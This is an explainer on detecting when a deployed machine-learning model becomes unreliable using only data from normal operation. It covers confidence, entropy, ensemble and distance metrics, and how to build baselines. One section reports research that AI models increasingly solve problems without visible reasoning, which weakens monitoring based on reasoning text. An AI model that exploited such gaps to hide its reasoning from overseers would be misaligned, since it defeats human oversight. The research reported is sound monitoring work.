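# Detecting when a deployed model becomes unreliable, using only data from normal operation

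## What the monitor must detect and what data it has

Monitoring a machine-learning model means collecting data from it while it is in service and judging from those data whether it still works as it should. Ordinary software monitoring covers speed, uptime and error messages, and a model can pass all of those checks while its predictions get worse. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini et al., 2026) notes that the system stays available and returns valid responses, and the damage appears only in the effects on users. The operator could check each prediction against the true answer, called a label, but very often the labels have not arrived and there are no past failures to learn from. The operator does have a record of cases in which the model worked.

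In March 2020, this kind of decline affected a model that the grocery delivery company Instacart uses to predict whether a given product will be on the shelf at a given store. Vanian (2020), in *How Instacart fixed its A.I. and keeps up with the coronavirus pandemic*, reported that the accuracy figure Instacart tracked for these predictions fell from 93% to 61%, starting in mid-March. The model had learned from several weeks of data in which people bought toilet paper occasionally, but shoppers suddenly began emptying the shelves of it, along with wipes, eggs and hand sanitizer. Instacart limited the training data to the last ten days at most and updated its predictions every hour instead of every three hours. By June the figure had risen to about 85%.

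Instacart's engineers could see the fall because they got labels quickly from the people who do the shopping, who mark each item as found or not found. Brecker, Lins and colleagues (2025) suspect in *AI Impermanence* that the company still noticed too late, though Vanian gives no date for the discovery.

Even if the shoppers had reported nothing, the mix of products in customers' baskets would have changed within days, and a count of orders by product would have shown it. The model's predicted probabilities are less reliable evidence, because a model trained on earlier, calmer weeks might well have kept giving toilet paper a high chance of being in stock. How well a monitor works without labels therefore depends heavily on which number it tracks. Even a jump in toilet-paper orders doesn't prove that the predictions are bad. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues,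 2025) cites practitioners' reports that some shifts in the data do no harm and that some failures produce no detectable shift.

### Why labels and failures are missing

How long a label takes to arrive depends on the industry. In *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, Solozobov (2026) calls this delay the "blind period" and gives days or weeks for card fraud, where the bank waits for customers to report charges they did not make, and months to years for insurance claims and clinical predictions. For Zillow, an American property company that bought houses at prices set by an algorithm, the label was the resale price, which existed only once the house had sold again. The algorithm overestimated house values as the market changed. Brecker and colleagues put the loss at $304 million and say that the company detected the problem late.

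A simulation in *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) shows that late labels can keep a monitor from detecting a decline. Its detector uses labels, and fires when a classifier's precision (the share of its positive calls that are right) drops by more than 5% from the starting level. It fires soon after the decline begins if labels are instant, but never fires within the simulated period if they arrive a month late. This is partly because the simulation is short, with a month's delay taking up 18 of its 20 steps. But a real operator who relies on labels also gets no warning of harm that occurs before they arrive.

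Some labels never arrive. For example, a lender does not learn whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. Many companies also run language-model agents, which carry out tasks by calling software tools, without a person reviewing every task, so some runs are never labelled. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, describe how such an agent can stop before the task is done, raise no error and end with a fluent reply. Unless someone checks the result, the run is logged as a success.

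Collecting robot failures in advance to train a detector is expensive and sometimes dangerous. Cao, Crandall and colleagues (2023), in *Proficiency Self-Assessment without Breaking the Robot*, call data from abnormal conditions "costly and risky" to obtain, and for some robots only normal runs are safe to record. A more serious problem is that failures vary, so a detector trained on some of them may miss others. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, trained one robot policy (the program that chooses the robot's movements) to put a square on a peg. It sometimes failed to pick the square up, dropped it too early or too late, or left it on the peg tilted in one of several ways. Xu and colleagues mention an earlier project that gathered about 2,000 robot trajectories in roughly two hours to train a classifier of failure types. Two hours is not much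 for one task, but the collection must be repeated for each new task, and the list of failures is still incomplete.

### Three data situations

The monitor starts from nominal data only, meaning records from operation in which the model is known or trusted to have worked acceptably. The term "nominal" comes from engineering, and Saria and Subbaswamy (2019), in *Tutorial*, use it for the data against which a monitor compares each new input. An operator who also has labelled failures faces ordinary classification, made harder by the small number of failures. Another operator may have an unlabelled mixture of successes and failures, such as everything the model did last month.

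Papers use different names for these situations, which makes the literature hard to search. *ICLAD* (Wei and Armanfard, 2026) uses "unsupervised" only for the unlabelled mixture and calls training on nominal data "one-class". *H-Alpha Anomalyzer* (2025), a paper on images of the sun, counts one-class methods as "unsupervised" too. *FoMo-0D* (2024), which is about outliers in tables, calls the nominal-only case "semi-supervised" but notes that this may be a misnomer. *Deep Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* (2019) had already noted that "semi-supervised" covered two different settings, one with labelled anomalies and one without. Readers who see "unsupervised" in a paper therefore have to check whether the training data were all nominal.

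Clean reference data matter because a detector fitted to data containing bad cases learns to accept them. Olteanu, Rossi and Yger (2022), in *Challenges in anomaly and change point detection*, explain that outliers shift the fitted model of normal data towards themselves, which makes them look more normal than they are. Wei and Armanfard note that methods designed for clean data often do worse when the data contain an unknown share of anomalies.

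Nominal data still require some labelling, because someone has to know that those cases went well. Naagarajan and Streif take their reference from successful runs, which an operator can identify during deployment from their downstream outcomes. In their main test set, only 64 of 660 runs qualified. This is much less demanding than constant labelling, because the operator can wait once for a batch of outcomes, keep the good ones, and then monitor new cases without waiting for their outcomes.

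### A single bad case and a lasting change

An anomaly is a case that would be very improbable if the model were working normally. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) formally defines anomalies as the points x with p(x) ≤ τ, where p(x) is the probability density of normal behaviour and τ is a threshold low enough that normal behaviour seldom produces such points.

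In practice nobody knows p, and the choice of a substitute can determine whether a reading is flagged. Olteanu and colleagues give the example of a quantity whose true value is 100, measured with random error of standard deviation 1. If the errors follow a normal distribution, a reading of 105 or more occurs about once in 3.5 million measurements. If they follow a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails, such a reading occurs more than once in 2,500 measurements. A reading of 105 is therefore very strong evidence of a fault if the errors are normal, but could be an occasional false alarm if they are Laplace.

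A change point is the moment at which the distribution that generates the data changes. Olteanu and colleagues stress that the data are normal on both sides of it. Each side looks odd only by the standard of the other. The difference is easiest to see in a short series. Here are twenty invented confidence values from a classifier, in order of time:

| Cases | Confidence |
|---|---|
| 1–12 | 0.94, 0.90, 0.96, 0.58, 0.93, 0.82, 0.94, 0.91, 0.95, 0.92, 0.84, 0.95 |
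| 13–20 | 0.84, 0.81, 0.86, 0.80, 0.84, 0.82, 0.83, 0.81 |

Case 4 is an anomaly. The value falls to 0.58 and returns to 0.93 in the next case. A change point occurs between cases 12 and 13. The average is 0.91 before it, excluding case 4, and 0.83 after it.

A rule that flags any value below 0.75 catches case 4 at once but misses the lasting drop, because no value after case 12 falls below 0.80. Raising the limit to 0.85 would flag seven of the last eight cases, but also cases 6 and 11, which are ordinary. Over months of normal operation, such false alarms would accumulate.

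Another rule averages the latest eight values and fires when the average goes below 0.85. It fires at case 18, six cases into the drop. The dip at case 4 doesn't trigger it, because one bad value among eight lowers the average only to 0.86. Averaging makes the rule more sensitive to small lasting changes, but it delays detection and hides single bad cases. No single setting of either rule is good at detecting both lasting changes and single bad cases.

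The two alarms also call for different responses. A person can handle an isolated dip by reviewing one case and leaving the model running. A lasting drop casts doubt on the model and on every prediction it has made since the change.

### Counting hits and false alarms

To compare detectors, researchers run them on cases whose outcome they already know. Suppose a model handles 1,000 cases and fails on 20 of them, and a monitor flags some of the cases:

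| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model failed | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Model worked | 98 | 882 | 980 |
| Total | 114 | 886 | 1,000 |

The true-positive rate is the share of failures that the monitor flags, here 16 of 20, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of good cases that it flags, here 98 of 980, or 10%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are failures, here 16 of 114, or about 14%, so about six in seven alarms are false.

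That last figure surprises people, because the two rates look respectable. The reason is the rarity of failure. Write π for the share of cases that fail, T for the true-positive rate and F for the false-positive rate. Then

precision = πT / (πT + (1 − π)F).

If a monitor flags 80% of failures (T) and 10% of non-failures (F), its precision is 89% when half the cases fail and under 2% when one in 500 does. Test sets often contain a far higher share of failures than real operation, so a precision figure is hard to interpret without the failure rate in the data used to measure it.

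All of these numbers also depend on the operator's alarm threshold. A looser threshold catches more failures but raises more false alarms. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) summarises performance across all thresholds. The curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold changes. The AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher anomaly score (a number that grows as a case looks more unusual) than a randomly chosen good case. It is 0.5 for chance and 1 for perfect separation.

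The best single signal in Naagarajan and Streif's main comparison detects failed agent runs with an AUROC of 0.787. Naagarajan and Streif warn that precision stays low when failures are rare, and they recommend using the monitor to rank runs for human review. Olteanu and colleagues make the related complaint that researchers like to report AUROC even though practitioners need a yes-or-no decision, and a ranking leaves the analyst to choose the cutoff.

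Nominal data can determine only one of these four quantities, the false-positive rate. An operator can set the threshold so that 10% of known good cases would exceed it, as Naagarajan and Streif do, but cannot know how many failures will exceed it until failures occur. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) makes the same point about robots, stating that a formal guarantee of detecting failures would need both successful and failed runs for calibration. Published detection rates therefore come from tests on collected or staged failures, and tests in live service are scarce. Of the 78 sources in Naveed and colleagues' review that present a monitoring approach or tool, 45 report no formal evaluation, 24 report an offline or controlled evaluation, and nine report results from live production.

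### Where the methods come from

Much of this comes from industrial process control and is older than machine learning. In the 1920s Walter Shewhart, an engineer in the Bell telephone system, had factories plot a measurement from each sample of their output against limits calculated from the process's normal variation. When a point fell outside the limits, someone looked for a cause. In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page published CUSUM, which detects slight but lasting shifts by adding up small deviations over time.

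The other root is anomaly detection, also called outlier or novelty detection. Ruff and colleagues trace its first formal definitions to the 19th century. One-class anomaly detectors learn what normal data look like and flag data that don't fit, so they suit an operator who has no examples of failure.

Robotics researchers call this goal proficiency self-assessment. *Self-assessment of Proficiency of Intelligent Systems* (Gautam, Crandall and Goodrich) defines proficiency assessment as detecting or predicting success or failure towards a goal, in a particular environment and with the sensors, computing power and moving parts that the system has. *Metrics for Robot Proficiency Self-assessment and Communication of Proficiency in Human-robot Teams* (Norton, Admoni and colleagues, 2022) describes proficiency self-assessment as a robot's ability to predict, estimate or measure how well it can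 do a task in a given setting. A robot can assess itself before, during or after the task, and a run-time monitor does so during it. Cao and colleagues combined this idea with one-class detection in assumption-alignment tracking, which checks whether the assumptions behind the robot's design still hold as it works.

To build such a monitor, the operator first needs a self-assessment metric, a number that the system can compute at run time without the true answer and that should track how reliable the model is on a case. The distribution of this metric over nominal data is the baseline. The operator can use the baseline to set an alarm for single cases, and then another for the metric stream, the sequence of metric values after deployment. Because real failures are missing, the operator has to test both alarms on substitutes before anyone relies on them. The operator also has to decide in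 advance who looks at a flagged case and what would justify taking the model out of service.

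## Choosing the metrics to watch

A self-assessment metric is a proxy for an error rate that the operator cannot observe. It has to change when errors rise, stay steady while the model works well, and require little enough computation to run on every case.

With a few weeks of data from normal operation, an operator can plot a candidate metric to check that it stays steady, for example between day and night, and measure how long it takes to compute. Only tests that include failures can show whether the metric changes when errors rise. Computation time matters most when the goal is to catch single bad cases. A slow metric computed on one case in a hundred can still reveal a lasting shift, but it leaves the other ninety-nine cases unchecked.

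### Probabilities from one model

A classifier usually gives a probability pₖ to each class k and predicts the class with the largest. That largest value, the top-class probability, is the simplest self-assessment metric, and people often call it the model's confidence. Entropy uses the whole set of probabilities:

H(p) = −Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ

Entropy is measured in nats when calculated with natural logarithms. It is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, ln K for K classes, when all classes are equally likely. The output (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) has an entropy of about 0.39 nats, while (0.40, 0.35, 0.25) has about 1.08, close to the three-class maximum of 1.10. Entropy can also distinguish between outputs with the same top-class probability. For example, (0.50, 0.50, 0) has 0.69 nats and (0.50, 0.25, 0.25) has 1.04. Both metrics take little extra computation because the model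 has already computed the probabilities.

A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) that it writes. The usual summary is the average natural log of these probabilities over an answer, or perplexity, which is the exponential of minus that average. Many providers don't return these probabilities, but the operator can instead prompt the model to rate its confidence, say from 0 to 100, in a short extra request.

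### Disagreement within an ensemble

An ensemble is a set of models trained for the same task, for example from different random starting points. Let pₘ be the output of member m and p̄ the average over all M members. The mutual information

I = H(p̄) − (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ)

is the entropy of the average minus the average entropy of the members, and it measures how much they disagree.

Suppose two ensemble members predict (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9). Their average is (0.5, 0.5), with an entropy of 0.693 nats, while each member's own prediction has an entropy of only 0.325 nats. The mutual information is the difference, 0.368 nats. If both members predict (0.5, 0.5), the mutual information is zero but the average is the same, so an operator who looks only at the average cannot tell the two cases apart. In the second case, the members agree that the input is ambiguous, as with a scrawled digit that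 could be a 1 or a 7. In the first, they have learned different rules and the training data did not determine which one applies, which often happens on unfamiliar inputs.

Running an ensemble of M models takes M times as much computation as running one, and training it also takes more. Test-time dropout approximates an ensemble with less computation by running a single network several times and switching off a random part of it on each pass. Running time still rises tenfold with the ten passes used in *An Explainable and Actionable Mistrust Scoring Framework for Model Monitoring* (Bhaskhar, Rubin and Lee-Messer, 2022). Disagreement is informative only if the members make different mistakes. *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems* (Corso, Karamadian and colleagues, 2023), a survey of the field, notes that deep networks often don't.

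### Distance from familiar inputs

Class probabilities compare the classes only with one another. A digit classifier given a photograph of a dog must still divide a total probability of one among the ten digits. Distance metrics avoid this problem by measuring how far the input lies from the training data.

Raw pixels make poor coordinates for such a comparison, so the monitor takes the numbers h(x) that a late layer of the network computes for input x. These numbers are the input's features. The Mahalanobis distance, here in its squared form, is

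D(x) = minₖ (h(x) − μₖ)ᵀ Sₖ⁻¹ (h(x) − μₖ)

where μₖ is the average feature vector of class k in the training data and Sₖ is the covariance matrix, which records how widely the features of that class vary. Dividing by the usual variation is the point of the formula. If one feature has a standard deviation of 1 and another, unrelated feature has 0.1, an input that is off by 1 scores 1 when the deviation is in the first feature and 100 when it is in the second.

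Another option is the distance from an input x to the nearest stored examples. *MACEst* (Green, Rowe and Polleri, 2021) sums d(x, xᵢ)/i over the k nearest, where xᵢ is the i-th nearest, so the closest example gets the most weight. With a suitable index, the search time grows only with the logarithm of the number of stored examples.

Bhaskhar and colleagues built a monitor called TRUST-LAPSE on these ideas. It multiplies the Mahalanobis distance by a score based on cosine similarity, u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖), which compares the directions of two feature vectors and ignores their lengths. Using a random 2% of the training data as the reference worked almost as well as using the full set, with AUROCs of 0.858 and 0.866 respectively on one image task. On a network that detects seizures in EEGs (recordings of brain activity), the combined score distinguished recordings made at the training hospital from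 those made at other institutions with an AUROC of 0.771, compared with 0.647 for test-time dropout, the best of the alternatives.

TRUST-LAPSE also monitors the metric stream by comparing scores in a sliding window of 25 or 50 cases with scores from the training data. It uses the Mann-Whitney test, which checks whether the values in one group tend to exceed those in the other. Bhaskhar and colleagues simulated 1,000 EEG streams of 10,000 cases each, with changes inserted. The monitor misclassified fewer than a fifth of the cases in more than 93% of the streams. The simulation favoured the monitor, because they separated trusted from flagged cases by clustering the test results into two groups, which assumes that both kinds are present.

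Some metrics flag unfamiliar inputs even when the model can handle them. Bhaskhar and colleagues trained a network on spoken digits from one collection, and it also did well on digits from another. A good metric should therefore flag recordings of other words, but not digits from either collection. Dropout uncertainty separated the other words from the digits with an AUROC of only 0.64, but it separated the original collection's digits from everything else, including the digits the network could handle, with an AUROC of 0.82. TRUST-LAPSE scored 0.74 and 0.51 on the same two tests, so it responded mostly to the words. However, it depends on having an accurate network. With a weaker digit recogniser, which had 75% accuracy instead of 85%, TRUST-LAPSE no longer picked out the unfamiliar words.

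Language-model agents allow the same kind of measurement on their internal activations.

### Reconstruction error

An operator without access to the model's internals can train a second network, an autoencoder, on inputs from normal operation. The autoencoder compresses each input x into a few numbers and reconstructs an approximation x̂ from them. The reconstruction error, ‖x − x̂‖², is the sum of the squared differences between x and x̂. It is small when x follows the patterns in the autoencoder's training data.

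Suppose two temperature sensors normally agree, and an autoencoder has learned to keep only their average. It rebuilds the readings (20, 21) as (20.5, 20.5), with a squared error of 0.5. It rebuilds (20, 28) as (24, 24), with a squared error of 32, which reveals the sensor fault. But it rebuilds (60, 60) perfectly, even if the sensors have never been above 30. Reconstruction error therefore detects broken patterns but can miss extreme inputs that keep the pattern. Computing it requires one pass through the autoencoder per case. It doesn't use the monitored model, so a fault in that model doesn't change it.

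### Agreement among resampled answers

Most language models choose words partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. If the answers conflict, at least some of them are wrong. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, measure the conflict among n answers r₁ to rₙ as

U = 1 − (1/n²) Σᵢ Σⱼ s(rᵢ, rⱼ)

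where s is a similarity between two answers, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for equivalent.

Semantic entropy groups the answers by meaning, usually using another language model. In its simplest form, it is the entropy of the group sizes, −Σₖ qₖ ln qₖ, where qₖ is the share of answers in group k. Suppose a model is asked ten times what year the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened. Seven answers give 1932, in various wordings, and three give 1923. The semantic entropy is 0.61 nats, and U is 0.42 if s is 1 within a group and 0 between groups. Without the grouping, "1932" and "It opened in 1932" would count as a disagreement.

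These metrics need only text, so they work on any hosted model that accepts repeated requests. But they take a lot of compute. Hamidieh and colleagues, for example, use ten samples per question. The equivalent metric for robots is the consistency of a policy's proposed actions.

### Checks of assumptions

Every deployed system relies on conditions that its designers assumed would hold. A delivery robot's planner may depend on the wheels gripping the floor, and a credit model may depend on income being given in euros per month. A monitor can test such conditions directly, as in the assumption-alignment tracking of Cao and colleagues. For a quantity that the system can predict, the metric is the residual |measured − expected|. If a robot's commanded speed is 0.5 metres per second and its measured speed is 0.3, the residual is 0.2, perhaps because the robot is slipping. For yes-or-no conditions,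 the metric can be the share of checks that fail.

Simple data checks are also worth monitoring. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 works, lists wrong formats, missing values and corrupted data among the problems that lead to bad predictions. Checks for these problems take little compute to run and point to a cause, which an entropy value does not. They take more effort to build, because someone has to think of each assumption about the data and write a test for it. An assumption may seem too obvious to write down until it fails, as happened at Instacart with the assumption that shoppers buy toilet paper only occasionally.

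### Confident error

The most serious weakness of these metrics is confident error, in which the model is wrong but the metric looks the same as when the model is right. This happens in classifiers partly because training divides the space of inputs into regions, one or more for each class, and an input deep inside a region gets a high probability for that class even if no training example is near it.

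Green and colleagues showed this with a classifier of handwritten digits that was about 95% accurate. They first calibrated its confidence with standard methods, so that about 80% of the predictions made with 80% confidence would be right. Then they fed it 10,000 images of pure noise, and about 30% of the confidence values were above 80%. In another test, they added more and more noise to a classifier's inputs until its accuracy fell to about 10%, no better than guessing. The average confidence fell at first but then stayed near 50%. Someone monitoring average confidence would have noticed a change but badly underestimated the loss of accuracy.

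Confidence can even be higher on unfamiliar data. In the EEG test of Bhaskhar and colleagues, the network tended to be more confident on recordings from other institutions than on familiar ones. Its top-class probability separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.358, well below the chance level of 0.5, so an alarm for low confidence would have gone off mostly on the familiar recordings. The test scored confidence by where each recording came from, not by whether the prediction was correct, so some of the confidence on outside recordings may have been justified.

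Language models can also be asked to rate their confidence, but these ratings are weak evidence of whether an answer is correct. In Kumaran (2026), *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, four models answered multiple-choice questions and then rated their confidence. The numerical ratings distinguished right answers from wrong ones with AUROCs of 0.51 to 0.68, depending on the model and the question set, compared with 0.62 to 0.80 for calibrated token probabilities. One model gave a rating of 100 more than 98% of the time on one question set, which would make its ratings stable in normal operation but useless for detecting unreliability.

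In a later step, Kumaran showed each model its answer again and had it choose between showing the answer to a user and replacing it with "I don't know". The ratings predicted this choice better than they predicted correctness, with a median AUROC advantage of 0.20 for numerical ratings and 0.13 for verbal labels. After Kumaran removed the part of the ratings that overlapped with the token probabilities, the remainder still predicted the choice but was close to chance on correctness. The ratings also predicted the choice better than correctness in four models that reason at length before answering. A stated confidence of 90 is therefore better evidence that the model will stand by its answer than that the answer is right. Kumaran did not test the strongest systems of late 2026, whose ratings may be better.

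Agreement among resampled answers does somewhat better in some tests, but not reliably. In one comparison in *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026), counting the distinct meanings among the answers had an AUROC of 0.70, while perplexity, which needs no resampling, had 0.71. A method that combines agreement with the model's own rating scored highest, at 0.72. All three methods were also poorly calibrated, with average gaps of more than 50 percentage points between confidence and accuracy.

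The choice of model can matter more than the choice of metric. *Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA* (2026) tests how well uncertainty predicts which of a model's correct answers about medical images will become wrong when the question changes. Two metrics labelled SC and SE, apparently self-consistency and semantic entropy, had an AUROC of 0.58 on one small model and about 0.77 on another. The negative log-probability of the answer label was steadier, at 0.81 and 0.78. A published figure may therefore not carry over to a different model.

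A weak metric can still reveal a lasting decline if the operator averages it over enough cases. Suppose the error rate rises from 10% to 30%, and the metric is normally distributed with the same variance on right and wrong answers. The average will move by three standard errors after about 160 cases if the metric's AUROC is 0.80, and after about 760 if it is 0.65. This calculation assumes that the new errors look like the old ones, and if the model makes all the new errors with high confidence, the average may never move.

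Hamidieh and colleagues look for confident errors by comparing the model's answers with those of other models. They compute a total uncertainty the same way as U, but each pair has one answer from the monitored model and one from another model. Subtracting U leaves the disagreement between models. If a model answers 1923 every time and all the others answer 1932, U is zero but the disagreement between models is 1, which reveals the error. Among the 5% of cases in which a model's own answers agreed most, disagreement between models was significantly higher for wrong answers than for right ones.

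Comparing answers across several models doesn't have to take more samples than querying one model repeatedly. Hamidieh and colleagues drew two answers from each of five models instead of ten from one, and found the comparison most informative for tasks with a single correct answer, such as factual questions and translation. However, the operator has to run or rent the other models, and the comparison fails when all the models share a misconception, which is a real possibility if they were trained on much the same text.

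### How much visible reasoning reveals

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and an operator can compute metrics from that text, such as how often it expresses doubt. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a post by the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes a common arrangement in which one advanced AI agent reviews another's actions and reasoning text. Metrics based on reasoning text work only if the difficulty of a task shows in that text.

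Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (December 2026) that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had expected. One test measured how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing any working. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for the earlier models in the test.

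Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* found a similar trend on 43 benchmarks from different fields. Without written reasoning, models such as GPT-5.5 correctly answered half of the questions that take people about three minutes. The length of question that models get right half the time has doubled roughly every year since 2019. The tasks differ, so the three minutes and the 40 are not part of one trend. Wang, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that models which predict text better after their initial training also reason better without writing. They expect visible reasoning to become less useful for monitoring as models grow.

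A model can struggle with a case, or get it wrong, and still produce short reasoning text that expresses no doubt. A metric that counts expressions of doubt may work on one model but miss the same errors on its successor. The operator should retest any metric based on reasoning text whenever the model changes.

### Choosing by access

What the operator can read decides which metrics are possible at all:

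| Metric | Access needed | Extra work per case |
|---|---|---|
| Top-class probability, entropy, perplexity | Class or token probabilities | Almost none |
| Stated confidence | Text output | One short request |
| Ensemble disagreement | Probabilities from several models | One pass per model |
| Distance in feature space | A layer inside the model, and stored reference data | One comparison with the stored data |
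| Reconstruction error | Inputs | One pass through a second network |
| Agreement among resampled answers | Text output | About ten full answers |
| Disagreement between models | Text output of several models | About ten full answers in total |
| Assumption checks | Inputs, sensors or logs | Almost none once written |

When only the model's outputs are available, as with many hosted language models, assumption checks should run on every case because they take little compute. Resampling answers to measure their agreement is worth the extra compute where a wrong answer would have serious consequences, and on a random sample of other cases. If the questions have one right answer, measuring disagreement between models is a better use of the same compute. Stated confidence is easy to record, but Kumaran's results are a reason not to rely on it alone.

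An operator who can read token probabilities should start with them. The model already computes them, and in Kumaran's tests they provided nearly all the power to predict whether an answer was correct. The stated ratings contributed a median of only 2% of the explained variation on their own. Token probabilities can also help show whether a provider has swapped the model. An operator with access to internal states can add a distance in feature space, which is the most direct way to detect an input unlike anything in training.

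No single metric covers every kind of error. Corso and colleagues compared more than 500 models on five aspects of reliability, including accuracy on familiar data, calibration and the ability to flag unfamiliar inputs, and found that these aspects were largely independent. A model may be well calibrated on familiar data and still fail to flag unfamiliar inputs, so an operator needs to watch for both poor calibration and missed unfamiliar inputs.

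Adding metrics helps most when they fail for different reasons. Both components of TRUST-LAPSE use the same layer of the same network, and combining them raised the AUROC on spoken digits only from 0.728 (for the distance alone) to 0.739. An entropy, a feature distance and a few assumption checks have less in common. Each extra metric also adds false alarms. Three independent metrics that each flag 1% of good cases will together flag about 3%, so the operator has to set each threshold to flag fewer cases or accept more false alarms.

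## Building the baseline from reliable cases

The operator sets every alarm threshold from the baseline, so a mistake in the baseline affects all later alarms. Process-control engineers estimate normal behaviour from a reference period in Phase I, then compare new data with that estimate in Phase II. For a machine-learning model, Phase I starts with deciding which cases to include in the baseline.

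### Deciding what counts as reliable

A checked answer is the strongest evidence that a case went well. *Keep your Distance*, by Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues, describes SafeML, a monitor that compares incoming data with a data set that has trusted labels. The labels let the user separate the classifier's correct outputs from its mistakes before monitoring starts.

If a task has many steps, an operator can check whether the robot succeeded at the end instead of checking every step. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) sets its alarms from 19 successful episodes per task. But a robot can succeed by luck. One robot that Xu and colleagues tested had trained only on white and grey towels. It usually failed with other towels but could succeed. If an operator adds those successes to the baseline, the detector will treat unfamiliar towels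 as normal. It is safer to record the conditions of each episode and leave out successes from conditions in which the robot usually fails.

If the operator doesn't automatically learn the outcomes, people can review the model's work during a supervised trial of a few weeks. The trial should cover normal business cycles, such as weekends and the end of the month. For robots, the University of York's *Identifying sensing deviations* recommends keeping operator logs, calibration records and the system's configuration with the data, and ideally recording data from several vehicles in a fleet. Without these records, the operator may be unable to tell later whether an unusual week in the baseline came from a loose sensor or the weather.

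### One baseline for cases, another for the stream

An alarm for single cases needs a baseline of cases that went well, while an alarm for the metric stream needs a baseline of all the cases from a period of acceptable operation, including the usual share of errors.

Suppose a classifier is right 90% of the time, and its confidence averages 0.92 when it is right and 0.70 when it is wrong. Its average confidence over all cases is then 0.898. If the operator builds the stream baseline from right answers only, the expected average is 0.92, so the ordinary stream starts 0.022 below it. If confidence on right answers has a standard deviation of 0.10, that gap is almost five standard errors for an average of 500 cases, and the alarm would fire almost at once even though nothing had changed.

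*Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* describes this distinction in process-control terms. Common-cause variation is the ordinary fluctuation of a stable process, and special-cause variation has a specific source that someone can look for. Both can temporarily lower a medical model's performance, but only special-cause variation should trigger an alarm, so the baseline has to include common-cause variation.

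The operator also has to decide what error rate is acceptable and check that the reference period met it. Checking a random sample of cases is enough. If 10% of 200 sampled cases are wrong, the error rate for the period is 10%, give or take about four percentage points.

### Fitting, calibration and test cases

The operator divides the selected cases into fitting, calibration and test sets. They train the detector, for example an autoencoder, on the fitting set, choose the alarm threshold using the calibration set, and use the test set to check whether the finished alarm has the intended false-positive rate. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) explains that keeping the sets separate makes the scores of calibration cases and new cases comparable as long as nothing has changed, because the same rule scores both and neither influenced it.

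Cases from the monitored model's training data don't belong in the calibration or test set, because the model was fitted to their answers. On one data set in *Overconfidence is a Dangerous Thing* (2023), average confidence was more than 25% higher on training cases than on unseen ones. A threshold based on training cases would flag many good new cases as unusually uncertain.

The mistake is easier to see with a distance metric. The stored example nearest to a training case is the case itself, at a distance of zero. A threshold taken from nearest-neighbour distances on training data would therefore also be zero, and almost every new case would trigger the alarm.

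The record should usually be split by date rather than at random, with the latest cases in the test set, to show whether a threshold set in March still works in April. *dashi* (2026), which describes a software library for studying changes in data, warns that random splits mix old and recent batches and can make a model look more robust than it is. Related cases should also stay on the same side of the split. *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection* (2026) recommends treating all images from one batch, tool state or repeated specimen as a single unit. For a chatbot, the unit would be the conversation.

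York's underwater-glider project used 100,000 sensor samples for fitting, 100,000 for tuning the detector and 43,000 for testing. A simple chart of one metric can need far less data. *A Review of Measurement System Uncertainty Handoffs Across the Manufacturing Decision Lifecycle* (2026) cites a recommendation of about 100 groups of five measurements, or at least 300 single ones. With fewer measurements, the threshold has a large sampling error.

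### Separating contexts

A metric often has different normal values for different tasks, sites, hours or groups of users. Suppose a model reads typed and handwritten forms in equal numbers:

| | Average confidence | Standard deviation | Value below which 1% of cases fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.93 |
| Handwritten | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.63 |
| Both pooled | 0.85 | 0.11 | 0.65 |

A scanner fault now lowers the confidence on typed forms to about 0.80, which is 15 standard deviations below their usual average. The threshold for typed forms would flag nearly all of them. The pooled threshold of 0.65 would flag none of them, since it flags only handwritten cases.

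Pooling also causes false alarms in the stream. If the share of typed forms rises from 50% to 70%, the pooled average rises from 0.85 to 0.89, even though the model treats each kind of form as before. *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors* (2023) gives the example of a model that classifies photographs of animals. A batch of night images always differs from a reference set that also contains daytime images, so a plain comparison raises repeated false alarms, which hide the changes that matter.

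According to *Context-Aware Drift Detection* (2022), a detector should ignore changes that come from a shift in context and react to all others. But if handwritten forms become more common and the model makes more mistakes on them than on other forms, its overall error rate rises and a detector that follows this rule raises no alarm. The operator should therefore chart the mix of contexts separately. The context should also be something known before the model runs. If the operator groups cases by the model's predicted class and a fault makes the model misclassify some of them, the detector will compare those cases with the wrong baseline.

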